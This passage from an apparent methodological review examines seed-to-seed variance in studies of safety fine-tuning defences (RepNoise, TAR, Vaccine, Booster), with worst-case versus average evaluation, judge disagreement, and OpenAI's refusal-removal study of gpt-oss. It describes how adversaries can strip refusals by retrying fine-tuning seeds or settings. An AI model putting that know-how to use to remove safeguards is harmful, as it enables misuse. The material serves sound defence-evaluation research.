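They had not fixed any seed, and they sampled answers at temperature 0.7, so both the training and the answers varied. Sampling the answers could easily produce a difference this large by itself. If two models each have a 30% chance of refusing each request, the difference between their refusal counts on ten requests has a standard deviation of about two. The repeated run is therefore not evidence that training runs differ much, though a test this small could hardly have detected it if they did.

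Akram and colleagues acknowledge this. They calculate a *p*-value of 0.35 for the difference between five refusals and two, and 1.00 for the difference between five and the four in the repeated run. They estimate that distinguishing rates of 50% and 20% would take around forty requests per model, and that distinguishing 50% from 40% would take several hundred.

Akram and colleagues also varied the strength of each component over seven settings, and the refusal rates ranged from 20% to 40%. The two identical runs covered the same range, so there is no reason to read a pattern into these results. The measure of harmful content, a moderation score from 0 to 1 where lower is safer, was steadier. The two identical runs of the combined defence scored 0.315 and 0.329, compared with 0.411 for Vaccine alone and 0.401 for Booster alone. The combined defence therefore kept its lead on this measure when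 repeated, although each of the other defences had only one run and the test had only ten requests.

### One Gemma result and the conclusion built on it

In *SKIN-DEEP*, Lee and colleagues used three seeds for one crucial result and single runs for many of the surrounding results. They wanted to use a model's internal activations before fine-tuning to predict how fragile its refusals would be. Their fragility score is higher when harmful and harmless requests produce clearly separate activations, especially in later layers and along directions that differ from one that earlier researchers had linked to refusal.

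To compare the score with behaviour, they fine-tuned seven models with LoRA on increasingly large sets of harmless instructions and tested each model on 50 harmful requests. Before fine-tuning, five of the seven complied with at most 10% of the requests, and the main conclusion is about those five.

| Model | Fragility score | Harmful compliance before | After the smallest training set | After the largest training set |
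|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gemma-2-9B | 1.315 | 0.02 | 0.00 | 0.68 (mean of three seeds) |
| Qwen-2.5-3B | 1.468 | 0.04 | 0.02 | 1.00 |
| Qwen-2.5-7B | 1.670 | 0.00 | 0.04 | 1.00 |
| Qwen-2.5-14B | 1.899 | 0.00 | 0.00 | 1.00 |
| Tulu-3-8B | 2.285 | 0.04 | 0.80 | 1.00 |

The model with the lowest fragility score, Gemma, also had the lowest harmful-compliance rate after training on the largest set.

Lee and colleagues give Gemma's mean rate of harmful answers over three runs as 0.68, with a standard deviation of 0.17 and a range from 0.48 to 0.80. For the mean to be 0.68, the middle run must have had a rate of 0.76, which also fits the standard deviation. On 50 requests, these rates correspond to 24, 38 and 40 harmful answers. A researcher with only the lowest run would have reported that Gemma complied with about half the requests, and one with only the highest would have reported four fifths.

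The comparison with smaller training sets is stranger. Gemma complied with no requests after training on the smallest set and with every request after each of the next five, but its compliance rate fell to 0.68 after the largest. Lee and colleagues made only one run at each of the smaller sizes. If those sizes had the same spread as the largest, five results of 1.00 in a row would be very unlikely, so the drop is probably real in some sense. But without repeated runs at the smaller sizes, we cannot tell whether Gemma became safer again because of the additional harmless data or something else in the larger set, or whether the smaller sets would also have produced lower rates with other seeds.

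The association depends almost entirely on this one cell of the table, because every other model had a rate of 1.00 after training on the largest set. Even if the fragility score were unrelated to behaviour, the one model that differed would have had a one-in-five chance of having the lowest score of the five.

Other training-set sizes offer little support. Qwen-2.5-3B had the lowest rate after the second smallest set, at 0.94, and Tulu had the lowest after the third smallest, at 0.96, even though Tulu had the highest fragility score. These are differences of two or three answers, and all five models had rates of 1.00 after the next three sizes. The smallest set is more favourable to the score, because Tulu was the only one of the five to have lost most of its refusals at that point, but that result also comes from a single run.

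Still, the repeated runs made the conclusion more secure. Gemma stayed below full compliance with all three seeds, so it ranks last whichever seed is used. By the calculation in the previous section, three out of three gives a lower limit of 0.37 on the probability of staying below full compliance. Of the other four models, Lee and colleagues repeated only Qwen-2.5-7B, which reached full compliance every time. They describe the result as an association within a small, mixed group of models rather than a calibrated forecast, and the data do not support a stronger claim.

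### When the seed makes little difference

The spread is not always large. In *Preserving Safety During Sequential Fine-Tuning*, the standard deviations were only 0.5 to 2.5 percentage points. Like the study by Fraser and colleagues, it fine-tuned models on ordinary tasks, in this case code generation, German summarisation and science questions, one after the other.

Rates close to zero leave little room for variation, which explains some of these small standard deviations but not all of them. When the training also included examples of refusals and of helpful answers to harmless requests, the rate was 1.1% on the Mistral model and 1.5% on the Llama model, with standard deviations of 1.0 and 0.6 points. After ordinary training, the Llama model's rate was 41.0%, which could have varied widely in either direction, but its standard deviation was only 2.5 points, or six answers out of 240. Another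 method, which keeps the model's outputs on a set of stored examples close to those of the original, left the Mistral model at 45.4%, with a standard deviation of 1.8 points.

Three seeds are few, but groups of three can be combined. If the two results just mentioned and the Mistral model's 75.3% after ordinary training all share the same underlying spread, their combined standard deviation is 1.9 points, with an upper 95% limit of about 4.3. Even that limit is well below the 15 to 20 points of RepNoise. For fine-tuning like this, a single run probably gives the harmful-compliance rate to within several points.

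The paper's main results come from one seed, so the repeated runs also show how far those results were from an average over seeds. For the task order run with three seeds, the main seed's rates after ordinary training were 2.3 points above the three-seed average on the Llama model and 0.9 points above it on the Mistral model.

The order of the tasks mattered much more. With one seed and all six possible orders, harmful-compliance rates after ordinary training ranged from 19.6% to 52.1% for the Llama model and from 57.9% to 76.2% for the Mistral model. Repeating one order many times would have given a precise figure but missed most of the variation.

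The seed comparison covers only one task order, and the spread might be wider in another. Results also varied more across the same runs on other measures. On harmless requests that resemble harmful ones, the Llama model's refusal rate had standard deviations of 4.6 and 4.7 points under two of the training methods, so a small spread in harmful compliance does not guarantee a small spread in needless refusals.

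Even with such small spreads, some differences are too small to measure reliably with a single run. On the Llama model, refusal examples alone gave an average of 1.2% over three task orders, and combining them with the method that preserves the original outputs gave 1.4%. A different seed could easily change which is lower.

### Five runs of one model or one run of five

Computing time is limited, and Fraser and colleagues ask reviewers to weigh single runs of five different models against five runs of one model, which give a more robust estimate. They do not give a general rule, and the right choice depends on the claim a study makes.

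Suppose that a researcher wants to know a defence's average effect across many models. Let the true effect vary between models with standard deviation τ, and let runs on the same model vary with standard deviation σ. If the researcher tests *m* models with *k* runs each, the variance of the estimated average is

$$\frac{\tau^2}{m} + \frac{\sigma^2}{mk}.$$

If the total number of runs, *mk*, is fixed, the σ² term stays the same however the researcher divides the runs, while the τ² term shrinks as the number of models grows. For this purpose, one run on each of five models is better than five runs on one, whatever the size of σ. The same reasoning applies to task orders. On the Llama model in the sequential study, trying another order was far more informative than trying another seed.

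The drawback is that a single run per model cannot separate differences between models from differences between seeds. If a defence works on three models and fails on two, the researcher does not know whether the models differ or whether two of the runs were unlucky. Results from other models are also little help with a claim about one checkpoint, or about which of two defences protects it better. Such claims need repeated runs on that checkpoint. Nguyen and colleagues were making a claim of this kind when their first seed gave a misleading result.

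A compromise is to test many models or settings once and repeat a few of them to estimate σ, as the sequential study did. This works only if the repeated cases resemble the rest. In a comparison of defences, it means repeating every defence, including the competitors. Three runs of BECON alone would have suggested a spread of less than 2 points and would not have shown that RepNoise varies more. It also means choosing the settings before seeing which defence did better.

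## The view that the worst run is the one that counts

Some people judge a defence by its worst run because someone who wants a model without refusals can repeat the training with other seeds, test each result and keep the model that refuses least. A developer who fine-tunes a model only once usually has to work with whatever that run produces. If a defence holds in four runs out of five, its average score will look good, but a person who trains five models will probably get at least one in which it failed.

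### Average-case safety and worst-case security

Qi, Wei and colleagues (2025) distinguish average-case safety from worst-case security in *On Evaluating the Durability of Safeguards for Open-Weight LLMs*. Average-case safety concerns ordinary users, who might weaken a model's safeguards by accident. Worst-case security concerns adversaries, and the developer aims to stop all of them. They think most stakeholders want both but care more about security, because a single successful adversary could cause critical harm.

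The average and the worst run can favour different defences, as an invented example shows. Under defence A, every fine-tuning run ends with a harmful-compliance rate of 30%. Under defence B, four runs in five end at 10% and the fifth at 90%, so B has the better average, at 26%. An adversary who can do ten runs would much rather face B. A developer who trains once might also prefer A despite its worse average, because B has a one-in-five chance of producing a very unsafe model, so the spread matters to ordinary developers too.

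To see by how much, let *p* be the probability that a randomly chosen seed defeats the defence. A single run leaves the defence standing with probability 1 − *p*. If the checkpoint, data and settings stay the same and the adversary picks seeds at random, the runs are independent, and all *n* of them fail with probability (1 − *p*)ⁿ. The chance of at least one success is therefore

$$P(\text{at least one success}) = 1-(1-p)^n.$$

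For defence B, *p* is 0.2:

| Runs | Chance that at least one defeats B | Average of the highest rate under B | Highest rate under A |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 20% | 26% | 30% |
| 3 | 49% | 49% | 30% |
| 5 | 67% | 64% | 30% |
| 10 | 89% | 81% | 30% |

Even a very small *p* gives little protection if attempts are easy to repeat. Nguyen, Menon and colleagues (2026), in *Concerns in Benchmarking Jailbreaks*, use the same formula for repeated attempts to get a harmful answer from one model. If each attempt has a 1% chance of success, the chance that at least one of 90 attempts succeeds is about 60%. They add that the formula may not hold when attempts build on one another or when some requests are harder than others.

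A similar caution applies to training runs if *p* is an average over different checkpoints. Suppose a defence fails with every seed on one checkpoint in five and with no seed on the other four. An adversary with a randomly chosen checkpoint has a 20% chance of success whether they train once or ten times, because changing the seed does not change the result. The figures of 67% and 89% apply only if *p* is 0.2 for the adversary's particular checkpoint.

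The average still has some use in security. If each run succeeds with probability *p*, the adversary needs 1/*p* runs on average to get one success, so a defence that lowers *p* from 1 to 0.2 raises the expected number of runs from one to five. Qi and colleagues accept that making attacks harder can be valuable, but they do not count it as worst-case security.

### Five seeds for RepNoise and TAR

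Qi and colleagues re-tested two defences whose developers had presented them as durable. One was RepNoise. Its developers had reported that a protected model still refused over 90% of harmful test questions after harmful fine-tuning.

The original RepNoise code did not shuffle the training data, and the fine-tuned model answered at temperature zero. The evaluation therefore had no randomness, so the developers could not see how much results varied between runs.

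Qi and colleagues fine-tuned the released checkpoint five times with different seeds. They used the same code, data, settings and judge, except that they turned shuffling on. The published figures fell within the range of the five runs, and they could reproduce those figures with shuffling off. But in two of the settings, the worst run had almost the same harmfulness score as an undefended Llama-2 chat model after the same fine-tuning. The published figures were correct for one order of the data, but they were a poor guide to what an adversary could get by trying a few others.

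*Tamper-Resistant Safeguards for Open-Weight LLMs* (Tamirisa, Bharathi and colleagues, 2024) introduced the other defence, TAR. During training, TAR simulates fine-tuning attacks and adjusts the model so that its safeguard survives them. Tamirisa and colleagues built one version to keep hazardous knowledge out of a model's answers and another to preserve refusals. Qi and colleagues tested only the knowledge version, because the reported benefit for refusals was marginal. After fine-tuning, attempts to get harmful answers succeeded 63.9% of the time on average with TAR and 72.5% without it.

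The TAR re-test is evidence about seeds and defences, but not directly about refusals, because it measured accuracy on multiple-choice questions about biosecurity, where guessing gives 25%. The original paper reported accuracy of roughly 25% after two of the attacks and about 45% after a third. Qi and colleagues repeated each attack with five seeds. The original figures fell within the range of their results, but the highest accuracy passed 60% for all three attacks, close to the accuracy of the model without TAR.

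These three attacks changed all of the model's weights, so there was no adapter with random starting values. In a LoRA run, those starting values would be a second source of variation, along with the order of the data.

The TAR result gives a rough idea of *p*. For each of the three attacks, at least one of the five runs got past 60%. If all three attacks had the same *p*, the chance of this would be [1 − (1 − *p*)⁵]³, which falls to 5% when *p* is about 0.09. So each run probably had at least a 9% chance of passing 60%, and the chance may have been much higher. With a *p* of 0.09, an adversary would need eight runs to have a better than even chance of getting one past 60%.

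In a later version of their paper, Tamirisa and colleagues confirmed that TAR's robustness under long fine-tuning varied with the order of the data. They had missed this because of a software fault. A data-loading component replaced their chosen seeds with a default seed, so every data order in their tests had already appeared in TAR's training. After they corrected the fault, the results of five repeats of one attack agreed for the first half of the fine-tuning and then diverged. They now stress durability over hundreds of training steps, rather than the thousands that Qi and colleagues understood them to claim, and they average each attack over three seeds.

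That is an improvement, but an average over three seeds does not show the worst one. Qi and colleagues make a similar criticism of averages over different attacks. The original TAR paper averaged its results over 28 attacks, 20 of which were variants of one approach, while the two most effective made up only a fourteenth of the total. If 26 attacks left accuracy at 25% and two raised it to 70%, the mean would be 28%, and a reader would think the defence had held.

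Qi and colleagues also found that small changes other than the seed could defeat both defences.

### More runs give a higher maximum

One objection to judging a defence by its worst run is that the result depends on the number of runs. A defence tested with fifty seeds will tend to look worse than an equally good one tested with five, so a researcher could make a defence look stronger by testing it less. *A Boo(n) for Evaluating Architecture Performance* (2018) raises this problem for machine learning in general, where researchers often report the best of several models. The expected best result improves with the number of experiments, and papers usually don't report that number, so results from different teams are not directly comparable.

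Chouldechova, Cooper and colleagues (2026), in *Comparison requires valid measurement*, explain the mistake with a medical example. Nobody would call a treatment superior because its two-year survival rate was higher than another treatment's three-year rate, however many patients took part. They discuss attacks that use prompts, not attacks on a model's weights, but the same reasoning applies to both. The worst of five runs and the worst of fifty are different quantities, so no significance test can make them comparable.

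The remedy is to fix one number of runs for every defence. When the numbers differ, a researcher can estimate the worst result the larger set would have given with fewer runs. *Show Your Work* (2019) does this for the best model in a search. Let *F*(*v*) be the share of observed runs with a result of *v* or less. If someone draws *n* results at random from those runs, with repeats allowed, the highest is at most *v* with probability *F*(*v*)ⁿ. The researcher can calculate the average highest result from these probabilities.

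The three Gemma runs of Lee and colleagues had harmful-compliance rates of 0.48, 0.76 and 0.80, which give an estimated maximum of 0.68 for one run, 0.75 for two and 0.78 for three. The estimate for three runs is below the observed maximum of 0.80 because a draw can pick the same run more than once. In *Expected Validation Performance and Estimation of a Random Variable's Maximum*, Dodge, Gururangan and colleagues (2021) compared three such estimators. The two biased ones led to the fewest wrong conclusions about which of two models was better, so an estimator that is slightly off on average may still be the better choice if it varies less.

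How much the maximum grows with more runs depends on the spread. If rates follow a normal distribution with standard deviation σ, the highest of five runs is on average 1.16σ above the mean, the highest of ten 1.54σ, and the highest of a hundred 2.5σ. When σ is 2 percentage points, as in some of the ordinary fine-tuning described earlier, an adversary gains only 5 points from a hundred runs, and the average is a good guide. When σ is 15 points, the adversary gains 17 points from five runs. The worst-run view therefore matters mainly for defences that hold with some seeds and fail with others. In one of the settings that Nguyen and colleagues repeated, RepNoise and BECON had averages less than a point apart, but RepNoise's worst run reached 46% and BECON's reached 34%.

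Measurement error can also inflate a maximum. Suppose five models would each comply with half of all harmful requests, and a researcher tests each on 50 separate requests. The highest of the five measured rates will average about 58%, although the models are equally unsafe. Retesting the highest-scoring model on new requests removes this inflation, because luck on the first set does not carry over.

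### Five runs can miss a common failure

A few runs also give a poor estimate of how bad the worst outcomes are. If a defence fails with one seed in five, there is a 33% chance that none of five runs will show the failure. If it fails with one seed in ten, the chance is 59%.

If five runs produce no failures, the per-run failure probability *p* could still be as high as 0.45 at the 95% confidence level. An adversary who made ten runs would then have a 99.7% chance of at least one success. To show with 95% confidence that an adversary with five runs has less than a 10% chance of success, a developer would need 143 runs without a failure. Few researchers have the resources to do that for one checkpoint and one kind of attack, let alone for every attack they want to rule out.

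This objection is strong when the worst of five runs is used as evidence that a defence is secure, but much weaker when it is used as evidence that a defence is insecure. Apart from measurement error, further runs can only leave the worst result unchanged or make it worse. If the worst run matches the undefended model, the defence can fail completely, whatever further runs show. Five seeds were enough for Qi and colleagues because they were refuting a claim of durability.

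For the same reason, no formula can replace the missing runs. *Show Your Work* estimates the maximum only for up to the number of trials a researcher actually ran, and its estimate cannot exceed the best result observed. To estimate the maximum for more runs, a researcher has to assume a shape for the distribution, and a normal curve is a risky assumption for a defence that either holds or collapses. Under defence B, a researcher whose five runs all ended at 10% would estimate a standard deviation of zero.

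### A determined adversary changes more than the seed

An adversary has no reason to keep the data and settings fixed. The worst of several seeds may be far from the worst the adversary could achieve, and a researcher with a limited budget might learn more by trying different attacks than by repeating one with different seeds.

In *TamperBench*, Hossain, Tseng and colleagues (2026) tested 21 open models, some with added defences, against nine tampering methods. For most combinations of model and tampering method, they ran an automated search of 40 trials over the training settings. They scored answers from 0 to 1 according to whether the model complied and how specific and convincing its answer was. All 21 models had worst-case scores above 0.74.

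Hossain and colleagues report both the worst and the average score over malicious attacks, which can give different impressions. One 4-billion-parameter Qwen model's average score fell from 0.84 to 0.76 after further training by its developer, which looks like a useful gain in resistance. Its worst-case score fell half as much, from 0.89 to 0.85. They treat the average partly as a sign of how much an adversary might need to search, much as 1/*p* is for seeds.

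They also had to define the adversary's best result, because the model that refuses least may have lost so much general ability that its answers are useless. When they searched only for the highest harmfulness score, one Qwen model's accuracy on a general knowledge and reasoning test fell from 59% to 18%. They kept only trials in which that accuracy fell by no more than a tenth of its original value. The same rule makes sense for seeds, because an adversary would discard a run that produces incoherent answers, even though its refusal rate is low.

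But these searches cannot replace repeated seeds. Each trial used different settings, so a high score may reflect better settings, a lucky seed or both. If a defence appears to survive the search, the most dangerous settings may have failed only because their single trial used an unlucky seed. Researchers can reduce this risk by rerunning, with new seeds, the few settings that came closest to defeating the defence.

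Testing seeds also sets a minimum standard. Changing the seed takes no skill or knowledge of how the defence works, so if a defence fails under another seed, even an unskilled adversary could break it. Passing the test shows much less, and a claim of durability needs to state the limits on what the adversary may do. Qi and colleagues compare this to the rating of safes. One common rating means that a safe can withstand an expert with a limited set of ordinary burglary tools for 15 minutes, and it does not cover other tools or longer attempts. For a model, the limits would specify which kinds of fine-tuning are allowed and how many runs.

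Without such limits, worst cases from different papers are hard to compare. *Deep Ignorance* (2025), which studies safeguards created by filtering a model's original training data, notes that attacks in different papers vary in their models, data and training settings, among other things.

### OpenAI's worst-case study of gpt-oss

Companies have also used worst-case reasoning when deciding whether to release a model. Before OpenAI published the weights of gpt-oss in August 2025, its researchers fine-tuned the larger version, gpt-oss-120b, as an adversary might. In *Estimating Worst-Case Frontier Risks of Open-Weight LLMs*, Wallace, Watkins and colleagues (2025) say the aim was to understand "the ceiling for adversarial misuse". They assumed an adversary with technical expertise and a computing budget that could reach millions of dollars.

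They first used reinforcement learning to remove refusals, which brought the refusal rate on unsafe requests close to zero while preserving the model's general ability. They then trained versions to be as capable as possible in biology and cybersecurity. On most tests these versions scored below o3, an OpenAI model that the company had already judged below its high-risk threshold. The results contributed to the decision to release gpt-oss.

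Wallace and colleagues report 95% confidence intervals, which they calculate by resampling the models' evaluation results. These intervals show how precisely the tests measured each finished model, not how much another training run might have differed. The researchers report no repeat training runs with other seeds. They list noisy evaluations among the study's limitations, but not variation between training runs. They use "worst case" to mean the strongest training method they could devise, not the worst of several runs of that method.

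This hardly matters for the claim that fine-tuning can remove refusals, because one run is enough to show that. It matters more for the claim about capabilities, which sets an upper limit on what an adversary could achieve, because another seed might have produced a more capable model. Where the fine-tuned model scored well below o3, a different seed would probably not have closed the gap. But on one biology test it scored one point above o3, and the evidence in the paper doesn't show whether a second run would produce the same ranking.

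Outside reviewers did not treat repeated runs as urgent either. The evaluation organisation METR (2025) reviewed the method before release and classed six of its 17 recommendations as high-urgency. Those six included a request for refusal rates before and after the fine-tuning, but no request for another training seed. OpenAI had limited the review to changes it could make within 14 business days.

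Wallace and colleagues do consider repetition by a finished model. A person attacking a computer system can have the model try again until it succeeds, so they estimated how success on hacking challenges would grow with the number of attempts *k*. They used

$$P(\text{success within } k) = 1-(1-p)^{k^{\alpha}},$$

where α allows for attempts that tend to fail for the same reasons. If α is 1, the attempts are independent and the formula is the one for training runs. If *p* is 0.2 and α is 0.5, ten attempts succeed 51% of the time instead of 89%. They estimated that the model would need 367 attempts to reach 75% on the hardest set of challenges.

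Cost is also a practical reason not to expect many seeds in a study like this. If one run costs a large part of a seven-figure budget, the adversary cannot repeat it at will and is in much the same position as a developer who trains once. The worst-run argument is strongest where training is cheap, as it usually is with LoRA.

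## Where the variation comes from

When two runs that differ only in the training seed end with different refusal rates, training may have produced different models, or the test may have measured similar models differently. The three views depend on which it is. If most of the difference comes from the test, a researcher can remove it by testing one model more thoroughly, and a second training run adds little. If most of it comes from training, the researcher has to train more than one model to see it. An adversary who trains several models and keeps the one that scores as most compliant also gains only from real differences between them, because a lucky test score doesn't make a model more compliant.

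### The variance of a reported rate

Suppose that a researcher trains *k* models, gives each of them the same *m* harmful requests and takes *s* answers to each request, and that a judge labels every answer once. If the sources of variation are independent, the variance of the average harmful-compliance rate is approximately

$$\frac{\sigma_{\text{run}}^2}{k}+\frac{\sigma_{\text{request}}^2}{m}+\frac{\sigma_{\text{answer}}^2}{kms}+\frac{\sigma_{\text{judge}}^2}{kms}.$$

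| Part | What varies | Repetition that estimates it |
|---|---|---|
| σ²(run) | the trained models | training again with another seed |
| σ²(request) | how readily models comply with different requests | testing on more requests from the same source |
| σ²(answer) | the answers one model gives to one request | asking the same model again with another sampling seed |
| σ²(judge) | the labels the judge gives to one answer | having the judge label the same answer again |

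A fuller sum would include another term, because two runs with the same overall rate may refuse different requests. That term shrinks as either *k* or *m* grows.

The sum shows which kind of repetition is worth doing. In a hypothetical case, the average rate is 40%, the between-run spread is 5 percentage points, and the judge mislabels 2% of answers at random. Differences between requests account for two thirds of the variance within a run, and chance in the answers accounts for the other third.

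| Runs | Requests | Answers per request | Standard deviation of the reported rate |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 100 | 1 | 7.1 points |
| 1 | 100 | 5 | 6.6 points |
| 1 | 500 | 1 | 5.5 points |
| 5 | 100 | 1 | 4.8 points |

The last three designs all use 500 answers. Of these, asking the same questions again helps least because it does not change the two largest terms.

When two defences are tested on the same requests, much of the request term cancels out of the comparison, because a difficult set is difficult for both. Consistent errors by the judge add a bias that the sum does not include, and repeating the evaluation with the same judge will not reveal it.

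For runs tested on the same requests, it is possible to calculate the most that the test could have contributed. If the average rate is *p* and each run's rate comes from *n* answers, chance in the answers and random errors by the judge can together produce a standard deviation of at most √(*p*(1 − *p*)/*n*), provided that they strike each request independently. Here is that ceiling for four sets of three runs described in earlier sections:

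| Runs | Average rate | Answers per run | Observed standard deviation | Most the test could produce |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| RepNoise, longer attack | 32% | 699 | 14.8 points | 1.8 points |
| BECON, longer attack | 26% | 699 | 1.7 points | 1.7 points |
| Gemma-2-9B, largest harmless training set | 68% | 50 | 17 points | 6.6 points |
| Llama after three ordinary tasks in sequence | 41% | 240 | 2.5 points | 3.2 points |

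RepNoise's spread is about eight times what the test alone could have produced, so nearly all of it comes from training. Most of Gemma's spread also comes from training, even though its test had only 50 requests. The other two spreads are so small that the test might account for all of them.

Researchers who give an error bar for a single run usually calculate it from the number of test items, which leaves out variation between training runs. Kirouane and Petrocheilos (2026), in *Thinking in a Low-Resource Language*, compared the two sources of error. They used LoRA to teach models to reason in Greek and estimated the error from the choice of 1,000 test questions at ±3.4 points. They then trained one configuration three times, changing only the seed, which set the adapter's starting values and the order of the data. Accuracy was 76.2%, 68.7% and 76.4%, with a standard deviation of 4.4 points.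 The model always gave its most probable answer, so random sampling of answers did not contribute to this variation.

The 4.4-point figure comes from a test of mathematics, logic and common sense, so it does not apply to refusals, although the warning about error bars does. The same three runs agreed perfectly on another measure, because all of them reasoned almost entirely in Greek. The spread between runs therefore depends on the measure, and a researcher cannot infer the spread in refusals from the spread in accuracy.

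### One model, many sampling seeds

In *The Instability of Safety*, Larsen (2026) measured how much a model's answers to the same request vary with no further training. He gave 876 harmful requests to four safety-trained models with between 7 and 12 billion parameters. Each model answered every request 20 times, with five seeds at each of four temperatures, for a total of 70,080 answers. A language model labelled each answer as a refusal, partial help or compliance. For between 18% and 28% of the requests, depending on the model, the 20 answers did not all get the same label.

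Larsen used seeds for sampling and did no fine-tuning, so every answer from a given model came from the same weights. The figures are therefore evidence about σ(answer) and σ(judge), not about differences between training runs.

Many of the switches were also smaller than a change from refusal to compliance, because they involved partial help. With three labels (refusal, partial help and compliance), the average switch rate across the four models was 24.9%. It fell to 17.8% when Larsen counted partial help as compliance, and to 11.4% when he counted it as refusal.

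Larsen warns that evaluators who use different seeds could reach contradictory conclusions about the same model. This is right for a single request, but the overall refusal rate is much steadier. Suppose a quarter of the requests were coin tosses between refusal and compliance and the rest never changed. The refusal rate would have a standard deviation of 0.8 percentage points over 876 requests and 3.5 points over 50, which is enough to hide a modest difference between two training runs.

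The amount of variation also depends on the kind of request. Of 112 copyright requests, 89% were unstable, meaning that fewer than 16 of a request's 20 answers had the same label, compared with none of the 15 self-harm requests. A test with many borderline requests will therefore be noisier than one of the same size made up of requests that models nearly always refuse. Fine-tuning may add to the noise, since Fraser and colleagues found that repeated scores usually varied more for fine-tuned models than for the originals.

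At temperature zero the sampling seed does not affect which word is chosen, yet 5% to 12% of requests still received more than one label across the five seeds. One likely reason is that a graphics processor adds up long lists of numbers in an order that can change from one batch to the next, and the rounded total depends slightly on that order. When two words are almost equally probable, this difference can change which one is chosen, and the rest of the answer then changes too. Llama 3.1 8B produced identical text with all five seeds for 73% of requests, compared with only 18% for Qwen 2.5 7B.

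The other reason is the judge, which Larsen ran at its default temperature of 1.0, so it could label identical answers differently. It did this for 1 of the 643 requests to which Llama gave five identical answers, and for 9 of the 154 to which Qwen did. The judge therefore caused at least 9 of Qwen's 81 switches at temperature zero. If it were equally inconsistent across all 876 of Qwen's requests, it would have changed the label on about 51 by itself, though requests that always get the same answer may not be typical.

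Some repeated-seed checks involve no training. In *From Detection to Refusal*, Chu, Sun and Weng (2026) made models safer by multiplying selected weights by fixed factors, with no further training. Under one kind of automated attack, the average share of safe answers rose from 43.2% to 69.7%. They checked these gains over several seeds. Because the edit involves no training run, this check can show whether the attack and the test give steady results, but not how much a fine-tuned model would vary. In another experiment, the seed determines which components are randomly removed for a baseline, so "seed" has more than one meaning within the paper.

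### Other judges and other requests

Larsen also had two judges label the same answers from two of his models. They agreed on 89.1% of 35,005 answers, with a Cohen's kappa of 0.62. In most of the disagreements, Llama 3.1 70B labelled the answer a refusal and Claude 3.5 Haiku did not. Overall, Llama labelled 87.0% of the answers as refusals and Claude labelled 80.4%. Changing the judge therefore moved the refusal rate by 6.6 points, which is more than the between-run spread in several of the studies that repeated their training.

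If a judge made the same mistakes on every model, those mistakes would largely cancel in a comparison of two models, but *Refusal Localizes* suggests that they may not. The phrase matcher and the safety classifier disagreed on about a tenth of answers overall. When Lee and colleagues kept some layers fixed during fine-tuning, however, the share of answers that matched no refusal phrase but that the classifier rated safe rose from 7% to 30%. Of the 535 answers of this kind, only one was degenerate text, and two thirds contained an explicit legal or ethical warning. The protective measure had changed how the models declined to help, so the classifier detected an improvement that the phrase matcher missed.

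Changing the judge can even reverse a trend. In *Safety Measurements for Fine-tuned LLMs Should be Grounded in Capability*, Vishnubhotla, Dawkins and colleagues (2026) used LoRA to fine-tune four models on harmless data and tested them on 1,840 unsafe requests from four collections. They measured the rate of unsafe answers with Llama Guard and the rate of fulfilled requests with the SORRY-Bench judge. After training on general instructions, the rate of fulfilled requests was generally higher. For the smallest model, the two rates often moved in opposite directions. Between the first and fifth passes through the data, its rate of unsafe answers fell while its rate of fulfilled requests rose.

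The choice of requests had a similar effect. An 8-billion-parameter Llama model trained on school mathematics gave far fewer unsafe answers than the original model on the SORRY-Bench requests, but more on a set that the researchers had selected for clearly harmful intent from BeaverTails, another safety collection. The σ(request) term describes chance variation between sets of requests drawn from the same source, so it does not cover a difference between two sources that measure different things. More runs would make both results more precise but would not make them agree.

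Vishnubhotla and colleagues trained with several LoRA settings, and the shaded bands in their figures show the standard deviation across those settings. The bands do not estimate how much results vary between runs that differ only in seed, although they look like the error bars of a repeated-seed study.

They also found that some models that had learned to answer multiple-choice or yes-or-no questions with a single letter or word answered harmful requests the same way. Llama Guard labelled many of these answers unsafe, even though an answer like "B" helps nobody. An 8-billion-parameter Qwen model trained on multiple-choice science questions scored 35.8% unsafe, up from 6.8% before training, and much of that rise may come from this mislabelling.

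Repeated runs with different seeds can also produce models that differ in coherence. If one model is fluent and another is stuck on single letters, Llama Guard might give them very different harm scores. Further runs would confirm that the models differ, but the difference would be in fluency rather than safety.

### Why seeds disagree most near a threshold

As the earlier example with two seeds showed, the same underlying difference between runs is nearly invisible when almost no refusals remain and obvious when about half do. A simple model gives the size of the spread. Imagine that fine-tuning pushes a model some distance away from refusing, and that each harmful request has its own tipping point, beyond which the model stops refusing it. Let the average distance be *d*, and let the seed change it a little from run to run, with standard deviation τ. For small τ, the refusal rate then varies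 between runs with a standard deviation of about

$$f(d)\,\tau,$$

where *f*(*d*) is the density of tipping points at distance *d*. The spread is therefore largest where many requests are close to tipping.

Suppose the tipping points follow a normal distribution with a standard deviation of 1, and τ is 0.3. When fine-tuning goes just far enough to remove half the refusals, the refusal rate has a standard deviation of about 11 points between runs. When it goes two units further, the standard deviation falls to about 2 points. If the tipping points instead have a standard deviation of 0.25, the standard deviation between runs at the halfway mark rises to 32 points. Nearly half of the runs then end with a refusal rate below 20% or above 80%, so few runs are close to the average.

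The 90-run sweep in *Refusal Localizes* is consistent with this explanation, because the seeds disagreed only under weak fine-tuning. The most striking example of a possible threshold comes from a different task, labeling reviews as positive or negative. *Analyzing the Effect of Noise in LLM Fine-tuning* (2026) describes a Llama-2 model trained on this task with a form of LoRA. The researchers reversed 40% of the training labels and repeated the training with three extra seeds.

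| Seed | Accuracy with correct labels | Accuracy with 40% of labels reversed |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 94.5% | 95.7% |
| 22 | 94.5% | 83.5% |
| 7 | 94.0% | 27.2% |

With correct labels, the three seeds scored within half a point of each other. With 40% of the labels reversed, one seed was unharmed, one lost 11 points and one collapsed to below 50%, the score expected from guessing between the two labels. That third model had either learned many answers backwards or stopped producing valid labels. The paper attributes the spread to 40% being close to a critical level of noise, where the starting values and the data order can determine whether training succeeds or fails.

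That explanation is plausible but not established, since the researchers repeated the training at only one level of noise. To show that the spread is smaller at 20% and 30%, they would need to run several seeds at those levels too. Their single-seed results hint that the spread may be large elsewhere as well. On a question-answering task, the same model scored 79.0 with 20% wrong answers in its training data, 52.2 with 30% and 73.9 with 40%. Adding more wrong answers probably wouldn't improve the score, so chance in the training run may explain part of the dip.

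None of this concerns refusals, and learning from contradictory labels differs from a gradual loss of refusals. But refusals could also vary little across seeds under one condition and widely under another.

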